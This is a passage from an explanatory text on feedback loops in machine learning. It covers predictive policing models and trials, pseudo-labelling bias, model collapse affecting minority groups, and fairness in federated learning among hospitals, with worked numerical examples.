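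Oakland's police had turned the software down, according to the headline of Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. PredPol also objected, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered a related objection, that PredPol learns from crime reports and not arrests, by saying that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. This reply does not address the choice of drug crimes, which matters because someone whose car is stolen usually calls the police, while a drug sale tends to enter the records only if an officer notices it.

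### Two districts and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models predictive policing as draws from an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the district it represents and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

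Suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime, that the officer finds an incident on half of all visits, and that the records start at 60 for A and 40 for B. Over 100 days, the officer visits A about 60 times and B about 40 times, finding 30 incidents in A and 20 in B. The totals are now 90 and 60, still a 60/40 split. A's lead has grown from 20 records to 30, but this is not evidence that A has more crime.

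The 60/40 split is an average over many hypothetical cities. In any one city, early luck changes where the officer goes next, and A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting records. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, A's share will probably end up between 50 and 70 per cent. If they start with 6 and 4, the outcome is much less predictable, and B ends up with most of the patrols in about a quarter of cities.

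Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent. If the records start equal, B supplies 11 of every 21 new ones, or 52.4 per cent, which would also be its fair share of patrols. But these new records raise B's share of the total above half, so the officer visits B more often, and B's share of the next records rises further. Even when B has 90 per cent of the records, it supplies 90.8 per cent of the new ones. B's share can settle only at 100 per cent, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it does so with certainty, however few records B has at the start.

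Patrol shares may approach the theorem's limit very slowly. In this example, ignoring chance, A's records double 10 times in the time B's double 11 times. If each starts with 50 records, B then has 102,400 and A has 51,200, so A still gets a third of the patrols. If the rates were 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, B's records would double twice each time A's doubled once, and A's share would fall to 9 per cent by the time B had only 5,000 records. Discarding old records speeds up the process because each new record then has more weight.

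Reports from residents slow this feedback loop, since people can call from a district with no patrols. If the crime rates in districts A and B are 10 and 20 per cent, and the police give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, B's share of patrols settles at 73 per cent, compared with a fair share of 67 per cent. In the model, reports keep patrols from all going to one district and leave a modest error, provided that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

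### Discarding some of the records

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by keeping each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the 60/40 example, the police keep 40 per cent of A's 30 new incidents and 60 per cent of B's 20, which leaves 12 from each and correctly implies that the districts have equal crime. The old records still favour A, but their influence fades as new ones arrive.

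The researchers tested this with Lum and Isaac's data on the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. By estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the uncorrected urn model moved towards allocating every patrol to that district, while the corrected one settled near that share. The researchers also filtered the records fed to PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. Its predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct ratio.

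The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in one district than in the other, the filtered records will still overstate crime in the district with more searches. The correction also requires some patrols in both districts. Similarly, a lender that rejects everyone below a cutoff has no outcomes from that group to reweight, so it would have to lend to some of them before it could use the correction.

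### Many records, few representative ones

Policing is an exception to the simple account in which groups benefit from having more data. In the urn model, the feedback loop harms the district with more data, and the extra data cause the harm. Residents of a heavily patrolled district supply thousands of records, and each record is a reason to send another patrol.

"Data-poor" has to mean poor in representative data if the concept is to cover both lending and policing. Data are representative if each kind of case makes up the same share of the records as it does of the world, or if the operator knows how the records were gathered and can correct for it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites a comparison between crimes and earthquakes, which PredPol's method originally suited. Seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake is recorded wherever it happens, but whether a crime is recorded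 may depend on where it happens.

In the 60/40 example, 30 incidents in 60 visits and 20 incidents in 40 visits are the same rate. The records are misleading only because they list incidents without the number of visits, which a police department could supply from its own schedules. B's missing repayment data in the lending example is a harder problem because nobody has it.

Missing outcomes are also easier to identify in lending than in policing. A bank knows that it has not observed whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but in a count of incidents, a crime that no officer saw looks the same as a crime that did not happen.

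### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a test of predictive policing on real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day was randomly assigned a map made either by an algorithm of the kind PredPol uses or by a police analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report.

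The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests did not rise on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
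| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better predictions, since the algorithm's boxes contained more reported crime and arrests per crime did not rise. This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. The researchers disclose that two of them, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and served as its directors.

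The trial could not detect a feedback loop. It randomised days within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both the days assigned to the algorithm and those assigned to the analyst. It also could not detect a bias that the analysts and the algorithm shared. The researchers had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they note that they could not tell whether arrests were biased to begin with.

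Only about 6 per cent of arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside the boxes, so even a large effect there would barely have changed a division's totals. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 per cent of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real difference.

### Patrols that reduce the crime they look for

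In Lum and Isaac's simulation and in the urn, patrols only add records. Real patrols may also deter crime, in which case a targeted area would produce fewer records and lose its extra patrols. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found evidence of both effects in an American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, its police added burglaries to the list of crimes PredPol used to generate its patrol boxes. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare similar places with and without the instruction to patrol.

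Jabri found that patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. The direction of the feedback thus depends on the type of crime. A system trained on car thefts may correct itself, but training on offences that officers discover may reinforce the system's predictions. Patrols also widened the racial gap in arrests for both traffic incidents and serious violent crime, in the latter case because arrests of white people fell. Jabri measured how patrols change the records but did not follow the predictions through repeated retraining.

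A simulation based on real crime records suggests that the outcome also varies by city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together had a 75 per cent chance. With PredPol's method, police became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight combinations.

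The racial pattern was less consistent. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes they mostly shifted towards white ones. The gap sometimes narrowed for a while as the pattern of reported crime changed. Traditional hot spots policing, which maps where recent crimes cluster, also produced feedback. It was less fair than PredPol on average, although bias generally grew faster under PredPol. Semsar and colleagues treated police records as a complete list of crimes and ignored deterrence, so their simulation cannot establish which neighbourhoods Baltimore over-polices.

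### Patients whom nobody tests

Medical data can resemble either lending or policing data, depending on how a hospital treats patients who were not tested. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients in two groups have a disease, and that doctors test everyone in group A but a random half of group B. If the hospital trains a model only on tested patients, the model will estimate the correct rate for both groups. If the hospital counts untested patients as healthy, the model will estimate 20 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. If the hospital then tests in proportion to predicted risk, it will again test patients in B at half the rate of those in A, and the error will persist like the 60/40 split in the urn. In practice, doctors tend to test people who seem ill, so training only on tested patients would also give the wrong rate.

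*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on selective labels in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing. It is well established that outcomes are missing in these fields, but much less clear whether the gaps grow as organisations retrain their models. To find out, researchers would need records from several successive models in the same hospital or company, and outcomes for at least some of the people each model passed over.

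## Models that produce their own training labels and text

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so a developer may have labels for a few hundred photos and none for tens of thousands more. The developer can let a model label the rest. Developers also train new models on text and images that earlier models generated. In both cases, a model's mistakes can enter the next training set even if no user leaves and no lender refuses a loan.

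### How pseudo-labelling works

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an example and a developer then uses for training. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photos labeled by people and 9,000 unlabeled photos. The simplest pseudo-labeling procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on the 1,000 labelled photos.
2. Use that model to guess labels for the other 9,000.
3. Train a new model on all 10,000, treating the guesses as correct.
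4. If desired, repeat from step 2 with the new model.

Many current methods update the model's guesses throughout training. They make several altered copies of each unlabelled photo, average its predictions for the copies, and push the average towards a single label. The model then learns to give every copy that label. A correct label helps the model recognise the object under different conditions, but a wrong one makes it repeat its mistake more consistently.

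Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, argue that pseudo-labelling favours groups for which the first model was already accurate. Suppose the first model correctly labels 90 per cent of group A's photos and 50 per cent of group B's, and that nine tenths of each group's photos need pseudo-labels. Both groups end up with ten times as many labelled examples, but 9 per cent of A's labels are wrong, compared with 45 per cent of B's.

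Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on a group's error after pseudo-labelling. The limit has three parts, which add up:

- the share of wrong labels in the enlarged training set
- the indecision left in the pseudo-labels, which is negligible if the method commits to one label
- a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the total number of examples

Pseudo-labelling lowers the sampling error but adds wrong labels. By comparing this limit with the one for training on human labels alone, we can work out when a group should gain. At 95 per cent confidence, the share of wrong labels has to be below

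$$2.96\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_L}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $N_L$ is the number of the group's examples with human labels and $N$ is the total. For 100 human labels out of 10,000 examples, the threshold is about 27 per cent. For 400 it is about 12 per cent. A group with few human labels can therefore tolerate more errors, because it has more to gain from extra examples, but its first model will probably make more errors too. The thresholds compare two worst-case limits, and the proof assumes that the developer assigns pseudo-labels only once, so in practice a group might start to gain or lose at a quite different point.

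### The benefit ratio

To compare how much groups gain, Zhu and colleagues divide each group's improvement by the largest improvement it could have made:

$$\text{benefit ratio} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{ideal} - \text{before}}.$$

The ideal is the accuracy the model would reach for the group if every example had a correct human label. A group that goes from 60 to 80 per cent accuracy, with an ideal of 90, gains 20 of a possible 30 points, a benefit ratio of 0.67. A group that falls from 40 to 38 per cent, with an ideal of 80, has a ratio of −2/40, or −0.05. The gap between the two groups widens from 20 points to 42.

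But the accuracy gap can narrow even when the better-served group has the higher ratio. If one group goes from 80 to 88 per cent with an ideal of 90, it gains 8 of a possible 10 points, a ratio of 0.8. If another goes from 40 to 60 with an ideal of 80, its ratio is only 0.5, but the gap between the groups has narrowed from 40 points to 28. Zhu and colleagues call a method fair if it gives all groups the same ratio, which is a weaker requirement than equal accuracy.

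### Tests on photographs and comments

Zhu and colleagues tested two methods, MixMatch and UDA, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Classes with higher initial accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios. Accuracy on cars started high and kept improving. Accuracy on dogs stayed low when every class had 25 labelled photos, and it fell when five classes had 25 and the other five had 12. In a test with 20 labels for half the classes and 10 for the rest, two of the classes that had started with low accuracy got worse with MixMatch, and four did with UDA.

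CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader categories. The researchers trained models to recognise the broader categories, then measured accuracy separately for each of the 100 classes. Some classes had negative benefit ratios, and a developer who checked only the 20 categories would have missed these losses.

In most of these tests every class had the same number of examples, so unequal amounts of data cannot explain the results. The model was already more accurate on the classes that gained most, probably because they were easier to recognise. Pseudo-labelling can therefore turn a difference in difficulty into a larger difference in performance, and this is more likely when labels are scarce.

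The researchers also used the Jigsaw collection of online comments, which has labels for toxicity and for the groups of people a comment mentions. They calculated eight benefit ratios, one each for toxic and non-toxic comments about Asian, Black, Latino and white people. The table shows these published ratios as percentages, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Labelled comments | What the researchers balanced | Spread (standard deviation) | Average ratio | Negative ratios |
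|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Nothing | 19.28 | 12.5 | 3 of 8 |
| 400 | Labelled comments | 17.29 | 13.0 | 2 of 8 |
| 400 | Labelled and unlabelled comments | 15.29 | 13.7 | 1 of 8 |
| 800 | Labelled and unlabelled comments | 7.64 | 15.1 | None |

About two thirds of the reduction in spread came with the extra 400 labels. The average ratio rose only slightly, because some groups that had gained a lot gained less. For example, the ratio for toxic comments about white people fell from 41 to 24 per cent in the last step. This group had been one of the three with negative ratios before any balancing, so the losses did not consistently fall on minorities. With 400 labels spread over eight groups, chance could have changed any single ratio a lot. The groups are defined by whom the comments mention, not by who wrote them.

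Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that weak classes do not always lose accuracy. In most cases, strong classes gained more while weak ones gained less or did not change, and some classes with initial accuracy below 30 per cent improved. They suggest that a large network and a good method usually extract enough extra information for many classes to improve at once. Repeated relabelling may also correct some early mistakes, an effect their proof leaves out.

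Even when every label is right, a model that produces its own training data can end up training mostly on the kinds of examples it already handles well. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) studies models that answer questions about images. The model produces answers, an automatic check filters them, and the developer trains the model on those that pass. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the model answers 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones correctly. With one attempt at each question, easy questions make up 82 per cent of the new training data.

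### When model-made labels amplify a bias

People may use software to tag the photos they post online, and a developer may later collect the tagged photos to train the next version of that software. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analysed this cycle in *Data Feedback Loops*. They mention that Google researchers working on a translation system started to watermark its translations because they worried that the system would learn from its own output on the web.

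The paper's main example is a set of photos of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the most likely label labels every woman a nurse and is right 67 per cent of the time. A model that picks labels at random, in the same proportions as the training data, is right only 56 per cent of the time. But it keeps the share of nurses at two thirds, so its labels add no extra bias to the next model's training data. It also labels a third of the doctors correctly, while the first model gets all of them wrong.

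In their general model, the dataset grows each round by $m$ examples that people labelled and $k$ that the current model labelled. Bias is a single number, such as the share of women with the label "nurse". If each model's bias stays within $\delta$ of the bias in its training data, and $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does, then no later model's bias can differ from the original human bias by more than

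$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

Suppose every model overstates the share of nurses in its training data by 2 percentage points, and each round adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 from the model. The formula gives a limit of 10 points for the model's bias. At that limit, the share of nurses is 8 points too high in the training data and 10 points too high in the model's labels. The next batch combines human labels with an error of 0 and model labels with an error of 10, so its average error is again 8 points and the bias stops growing. If people stopped contributing labels, $m$ would be zero and there would be no limit.

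Taori and Hashimoto first tested this on a version of CIFAR in which half the pictures showed dogs. They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 per round. When the model labelled 80 per cent of the new pictures, its tendency to predict "dog" rose by 0.8 points and its average accuracy rose by 1.6 points over 90 rounds. When it labelled half of them, the increases were 0.3 and 2.4 points. Accuracy improved because the model had more data. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly can behave as if they pick labels at random, even when, like this one, they do not, and this kept $\delta$ small.

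The second test used imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In activities where about 70 per cent of the people were women, the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. With such a large $\delta$, the formula sets no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97 per cent of the time when most of the labels were model-made, and 95 per cent when half were. Most of the rise from 70 to 97 per cent, 20 of the 27 points, came from the first round of training, before any feedback. In activities with mostly men, the model came to predict "male" more often.

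The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences. It compared picking each word at random from the most likely options with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, used as a sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with random picking and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5 per cent with random picking and fell to 11.5 per cent with beam search. Feedback exaggerates whatever difference the model introduces, and the fall in toxicity was a harmless example.

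### Minority groups over successive generations

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed minority groups through as many as 40 generations of models. They used two datasets of digits, which they coloured to create a majority and a minority, and two datasets of faces. In the first experiments, each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. Accuracy on the digits dropped by 10 to 15 per cent over 40 generations, and differences in error rates between the groups grew. On FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race and gender, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 57 per cent to no better than chance within 10 generations.

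They then let the images deteriorate too, by training each image generator on the previous one's output. The images became useless for training classifiers after 15 generations for one set of digits, 5 for the other, and between 1 and 5 for the faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the smaller gender group shrank to 0 per cent of the generated images within 10 generations. That figure may not be exact, because a classifier counted the groups in 1,000 images per generation, many of them badly degraded.

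Minority groups remained in some datasets. In one set of digits, the generated images converged on something like an 8, which happened to leave the two colours about equally common. The FairFace images degraded but kept their balance of groups. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will dominate.

Their main experiments are a worst case, because every example came from the immediately preceding models. When half of the training data were real, the decline was much slower. A developer might not notice the decline, because each new classifier seemed almost 100 per cent accurate and equally good for both groups when measured against the previous classifier's labels. The decline appeared only in tests on the original data.

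### Model collapse and the reply to it

Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output, generation after generation. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Rare cases tend to disappear first, and later models produce an increasingly narrow range of output.

Rare cases can disappear by chance, even if each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Suppose 2 per cent of the original examples are of a rare kind, and each new dataset consists of 100 examples from the latest model. The next dataset has a 13 per cent chance of containing no rare examples, in which case no later model can bring them back. In the long run, the rare kind vanishes from 98 per cent of such chains of models and becomes the only kind in the other 2 per cent. With 10,000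 examples per dataset, the process takes roughly 100 times as long, so chance alone is mainly a danger for small datasets.

In this example each dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because new material on the internet joins the old material and does not displace it. They compared the two cases for linear regression, in which a model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of $d$ features. If each round adds $T$ examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the $n$th model is

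$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

when each dataset replaces the last, as earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that when the datasets accumulate, the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right).$$

The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data when it arrives, so it shifts the model a tenth as much as the first batch did and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. However many batches are added, the total squared error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

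| Model | Data replaced | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5th | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data limits the growth in error but doesn't remove the initial inequality. Suppose two groups have separate chains of models, and the first model's error is 0.10 for the smaller group and 0.01 for the larger. If the data each model generates are added to the earlier data, the gap of 0.09 can grow to at most 0.15. If they replace the earlier data, the gap reaches 0.90 by the tenth model. In both cases, the smaller group's error remains ten times the larger group's.

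Experiments with more complex models mostly gave the same result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with up to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output made every later model worse, while adding the output to the stories kept the error steady or lowered it. When the researchers discarded the original stories but let the synthetic dataset grow to the same size as the combined one, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the starting data helps even when models wrote it.

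The results for images of faces were less reassuring, because errors kept rising even when data accumulated, although much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include minor ones such as glasses. A small group in the data may disappear in the same way, even if average error stays within a limit.

Later work has refined the reply. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), earlier studies found that regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on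 synthetic data without collapsing if the model that generates the data draws only on stable sources.

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research literature, some of which conflict. It argues that warnings of catastrophe misread the evidence, and that more specific and likelier harms have received too little attention. The loss of small groups could be one such harm, because it can happen without a drop in a model's average performance.

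### Small groups in recent experiments

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that collapse most threatens communities with little data, including speakers of small languages, because generated data can more easily swamp a small collection of real data. Taori and Hashimoto's formula can quantify this. Suppose that in each round people add 1,000,000 labelled examples for a large group and 1,000 for a small one, and models add 100,000 for each. The bias limit is then 1.1 times $\delta$ for the large group and 101 times $\delta$ for the small one. If models instead added examples in proportion to what people supply, the multiple would be the same for both groups. The argument therefore depends on how much generated data each group receives, as well as on how little real data it has.

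Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had written. They began with 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In one version, the model received the opening words of a real biography and completed it. They then tested how well the model could recognise the professions of men and women from real biographies. The gap between the sexes, measured as the average squared difference across professions, rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds. The model's results increasingly favoured women among nurses and men among professors.

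In a second version, the model received three sample biographies and wrote new ones from scratch. The gap rose to 18.82 after two rounds but fell back to 13.45 after five. By then, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had dropped from 42 per cent to 25 per cent. A gap can close because the model has become worse for everyone, which does not help the disadvantaged group.

Proskurina and colleagues present the growing gap as an early warning, because it appeared while the model's perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, was still improving. But they calculated perplexity on each round's training data, which was largely the model's own writing, so the improvement may mean only that this writing had become more predictable. The first round provides stronger evidence, because the gap rose to about 16 in both versions while the MMLU score fell by less than 2 points.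 The model was tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

Counting a group's examples can also miss the loss of its most typical members. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators on a mixture of real clothing photos and earlier output, with some random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. The noise had changed other items enough for the classifier to accept them as bags, and had made the typical bags less typical.

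Zhang and colleagues measured this risk in a simpler test with points on a plane, where a rare group made up 5 per cent of the real data. Each round used 128 examples, including 40 new real ones. When all the synthetic examples had noise, the rare group lost more than half of its typical core in about 26 per cent of runs. Concentrating the same total noise on a quarter of the synthetic examples raised that share to 52 per cent. New real data in every round therefore did not reliably protect a small group, at least in datasets this small that kept no older examples.

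Developers often filter synthetic data to remove poor examples, and this can harm small groups too. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records. If a hospital has very few patients with a certain disease, a filter that compares synthetic records with the hospital's own may reject realistic cases of that disease as implausible. Qiao and colleagues prove that filtering against such incomplete records speeds up model collapse. In their experiments, diversity declined less when the institutions built a shared reference for the filter without exchanging raw records.

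## Hospitals and other institutions that train one model together

Privacy laws often stop hospitals from pooling patient records, but the hospitals can still train one model together. In federated learning, each institution trains the model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters. A small hospital can gain a lot from this, because it may have too few records to train a good model alone. But the shared model may suit other hospitals' patients better than its own.

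### One round of federated learning

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used federated averaging, the standard federated learning method, to predict COVID-19 deaths from the records of 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. A central server runs the training in rounds.

1. The server sends every hospital the current model.
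2. Each hospital adjusts the model to fit its own records.
3. The hospitals send their adjusted models back and keep the records.
4. The server averages the adjusted models, number by number, into a new shared model.

The rounds continue until the model stops improving, which took about five rounds in Brazil and can take hundreds elsewhere. The server usually weights each hospital by its number of records. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and sends back the numbers $w_k$, the new model is

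$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

Three hospitals with 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 records get weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose one number in the model sets how much a fever raises a patient's predicted risk, and the two larger hospitals send back 2 while the smallest sends back 5. The new value is the weighted average, 2.03. The small hospital would have about the same influence if all the records were in one place, so federated learning itself does not cause this. The result is the same kind of compromise that a shared model makes between groups of users.

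Some rules for combining contributions give the small hospital even less influence. To guard against faulty or malicious contributions, a server can take the weighted median instead of the average. A hospital with more than half of the records then determines every number, so in the example the result would be 2 whatever the other two hospitals sent. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) tested this rule on a collection of skin images in which one centre had more than half the data. The other five centres lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy by leaving, so they had gained almost nothing from taking part. Under other rules, one centre lost as much as 42 points by staying out.

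### How the gap between hospitals could feed itself

Gao, Yao and Wei (2023) argue in *Anti-Matthew FL* that this imbalance produces a Matthew effect. Hospitals with plenty of data dominate the training, so the shared model fits patients at a poorly resourced hospital badly. That hospital then relies on less trustworthy predictions, makes worse diagnoses, and generates worse data for the next round of training.

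The loop can also occur without patients leaving. Suppose the model misses a disease in a fifth of the small hospital's cases, and the doctors record those patients as healthy. The next model learns from the wrong diagnoses and is likely to miss similar patients again. This happens only if doctors follow the model and no later test or return visit corrects the record. Gao and colleagues use this argument to motivate their method but give no evidence that the loop has occurred in any hospital.

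The disparity can also compound if the hospital with 1,000 records leaves. The largest hospital's weight rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, and the shared model barely changes for the other hospitals. But later versions will learn nothing more from the departed hospital's patients, and if it rejoins, the model may fit them even less well. This resembles the retention loop, with hospitals in place of users.

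### Reward for contribution, or equal performance

One idea of fairness is that institutions should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) measures this as the correlation between participants' contributions and their rewards. Each participant's reward is a version of the model, which can be better or worse than what others receive. The paper argues that participants have little reason to collect good data if everyone gets the same model. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) adds that competitors may be unwilling to train a model together. A large bank, for example, may refuse to help if the model would let smaller banks take its customers.

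The other idea is that the model should work equally well for everyone. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, explain why each idea can be reasonable. If two hospitals have similar budgets and one spends far more on collecting records, equal accuracy ignores that effort. If a hospital has few records because of poverty or past discrimination, rewarding contribution gives the worst model to patients who probably already had the worst care. Gao and colleagues have hospitals like this in mind.

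The main practical objection to equal performance is that the institutions with the most data may leave. In the earlier example, if the largest hospital left, the other two would have 10,000 records between them. Under the square-root rule, their sampling error would be about three times as large as with all 100,000. A small hospital might therefore prefer an unequal arrangement that keeps the largest one in.

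*Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which participants with data of similar quality join as a group. If hospitals behaved this way, those with poor data might have only one another as partners, or none. Hospitals may also leave too early. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) reports that the shared model can be worse for a participant than its own model for hundreds of training rounds. Its method therefore allows a grace period before requiring the shared model to match what each participant could achieve alone.

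### When a small hospital does better alone

Donahue and Kleinberg worked out when sharing pays, using a simple task in which each hospital wants to estimate the average of some measurement among its own patients. Suppose that patients vary around their hospital's average with a variance of 10, and that the hospitals' true averages vary with a variance of 1. A hospital with $n$ records that works alone has an expected squared error of $10/n$. If a small hospital shares a size-weighted average with a larger one that has $n_\ell$ of their $N$ records, its expected error is

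$$\frac{10}{N} + 2\left(\frac{n_\ell}{N}\right)^2.$$

The first part is sampling error. The second part comes from the larger hospital's influence on the average and grows with that hospital's share of the records. The table shows the errors when the small hospital has six records.

| Larger hospital's records | Small hospital alone | Small hospital sharing | Larger hospital alone | Larger hospital sharing |
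|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.250 | 0.251 |

With a partner that has 20 records, both hospitals gain. With one that has 40, both would do slightly better alone.

The server can avoid this by making a different mixture for each hospital. In the last row, the small hospital's best mixture weights its own average at 57 per cent and its partner's at 43 per cent. This lowers its error to 0.96, and the larger hospital's best mixture lowers that hospital's error to 0.234. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that with personalised mixtures, a hospital with a fifth of another's records never has more than five times the larger hospital's error. With a single shared model the ratio can be higher, but only if at least one of the hospitals would do better alone.

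They also proved a limit on inequality for both methods. In this example, the small hospital's error is at most $2c+1$ times the larger one's, where $c$ is a tenth of the larger hospital's number of records. The limit is 9 times if the larger hospital has 40 records but 18,001 times if it has 90,000, so it does little to protect the partners of a very large hospital.

### Training for equal accuracy

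Gao and colleagues make equal performance a condition of training. Let $l_k$ be the shared model's loss at hospital $k$, let $f_k$ be its decision bias there, and let $\bar l$ and $\bar f$ be the averages across hospitals. Decision bias measures how differently the model performs for groups within one hospital, such as patients of different races. If it detects 80 per cent of the cases in one group and 60 per cent in another, the bias is 0.10 on the paper's main measure. The method sets three limits:

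$$|l_k-\bar l|\le \epsilon_{vl},\qquad |f_k-\bar f|\le \epsilon_{vb},\qquad f_k\le\epsilon_b.$$

The first two keep each hospital's loss and bias close to the average. The third prevents the method from equalizing the hospitals by making them all equally biased.

Training has three stages.

1. For 750 rounds, the method lowers the average loss while keeping the bias at every hospital below its limit.
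2. For another 750 rounds, it brings the hospitals' losses and biases closer together without raising the average loss.
3. For the last 500 rounds, it lowers the loss of the worst-off hospital without raising any other hospital's loss.

The aim is a Pareto-optimal model, in which no hospital's loss can fall without raising another's or breaking a limit. The averages $\bar l$ and $\bar f$ give every hospital equal weight, whatever its size. In the example with 100,000 records, the smallest hospital's weight in the average loss would therefore rise from 1 per cent to a third.

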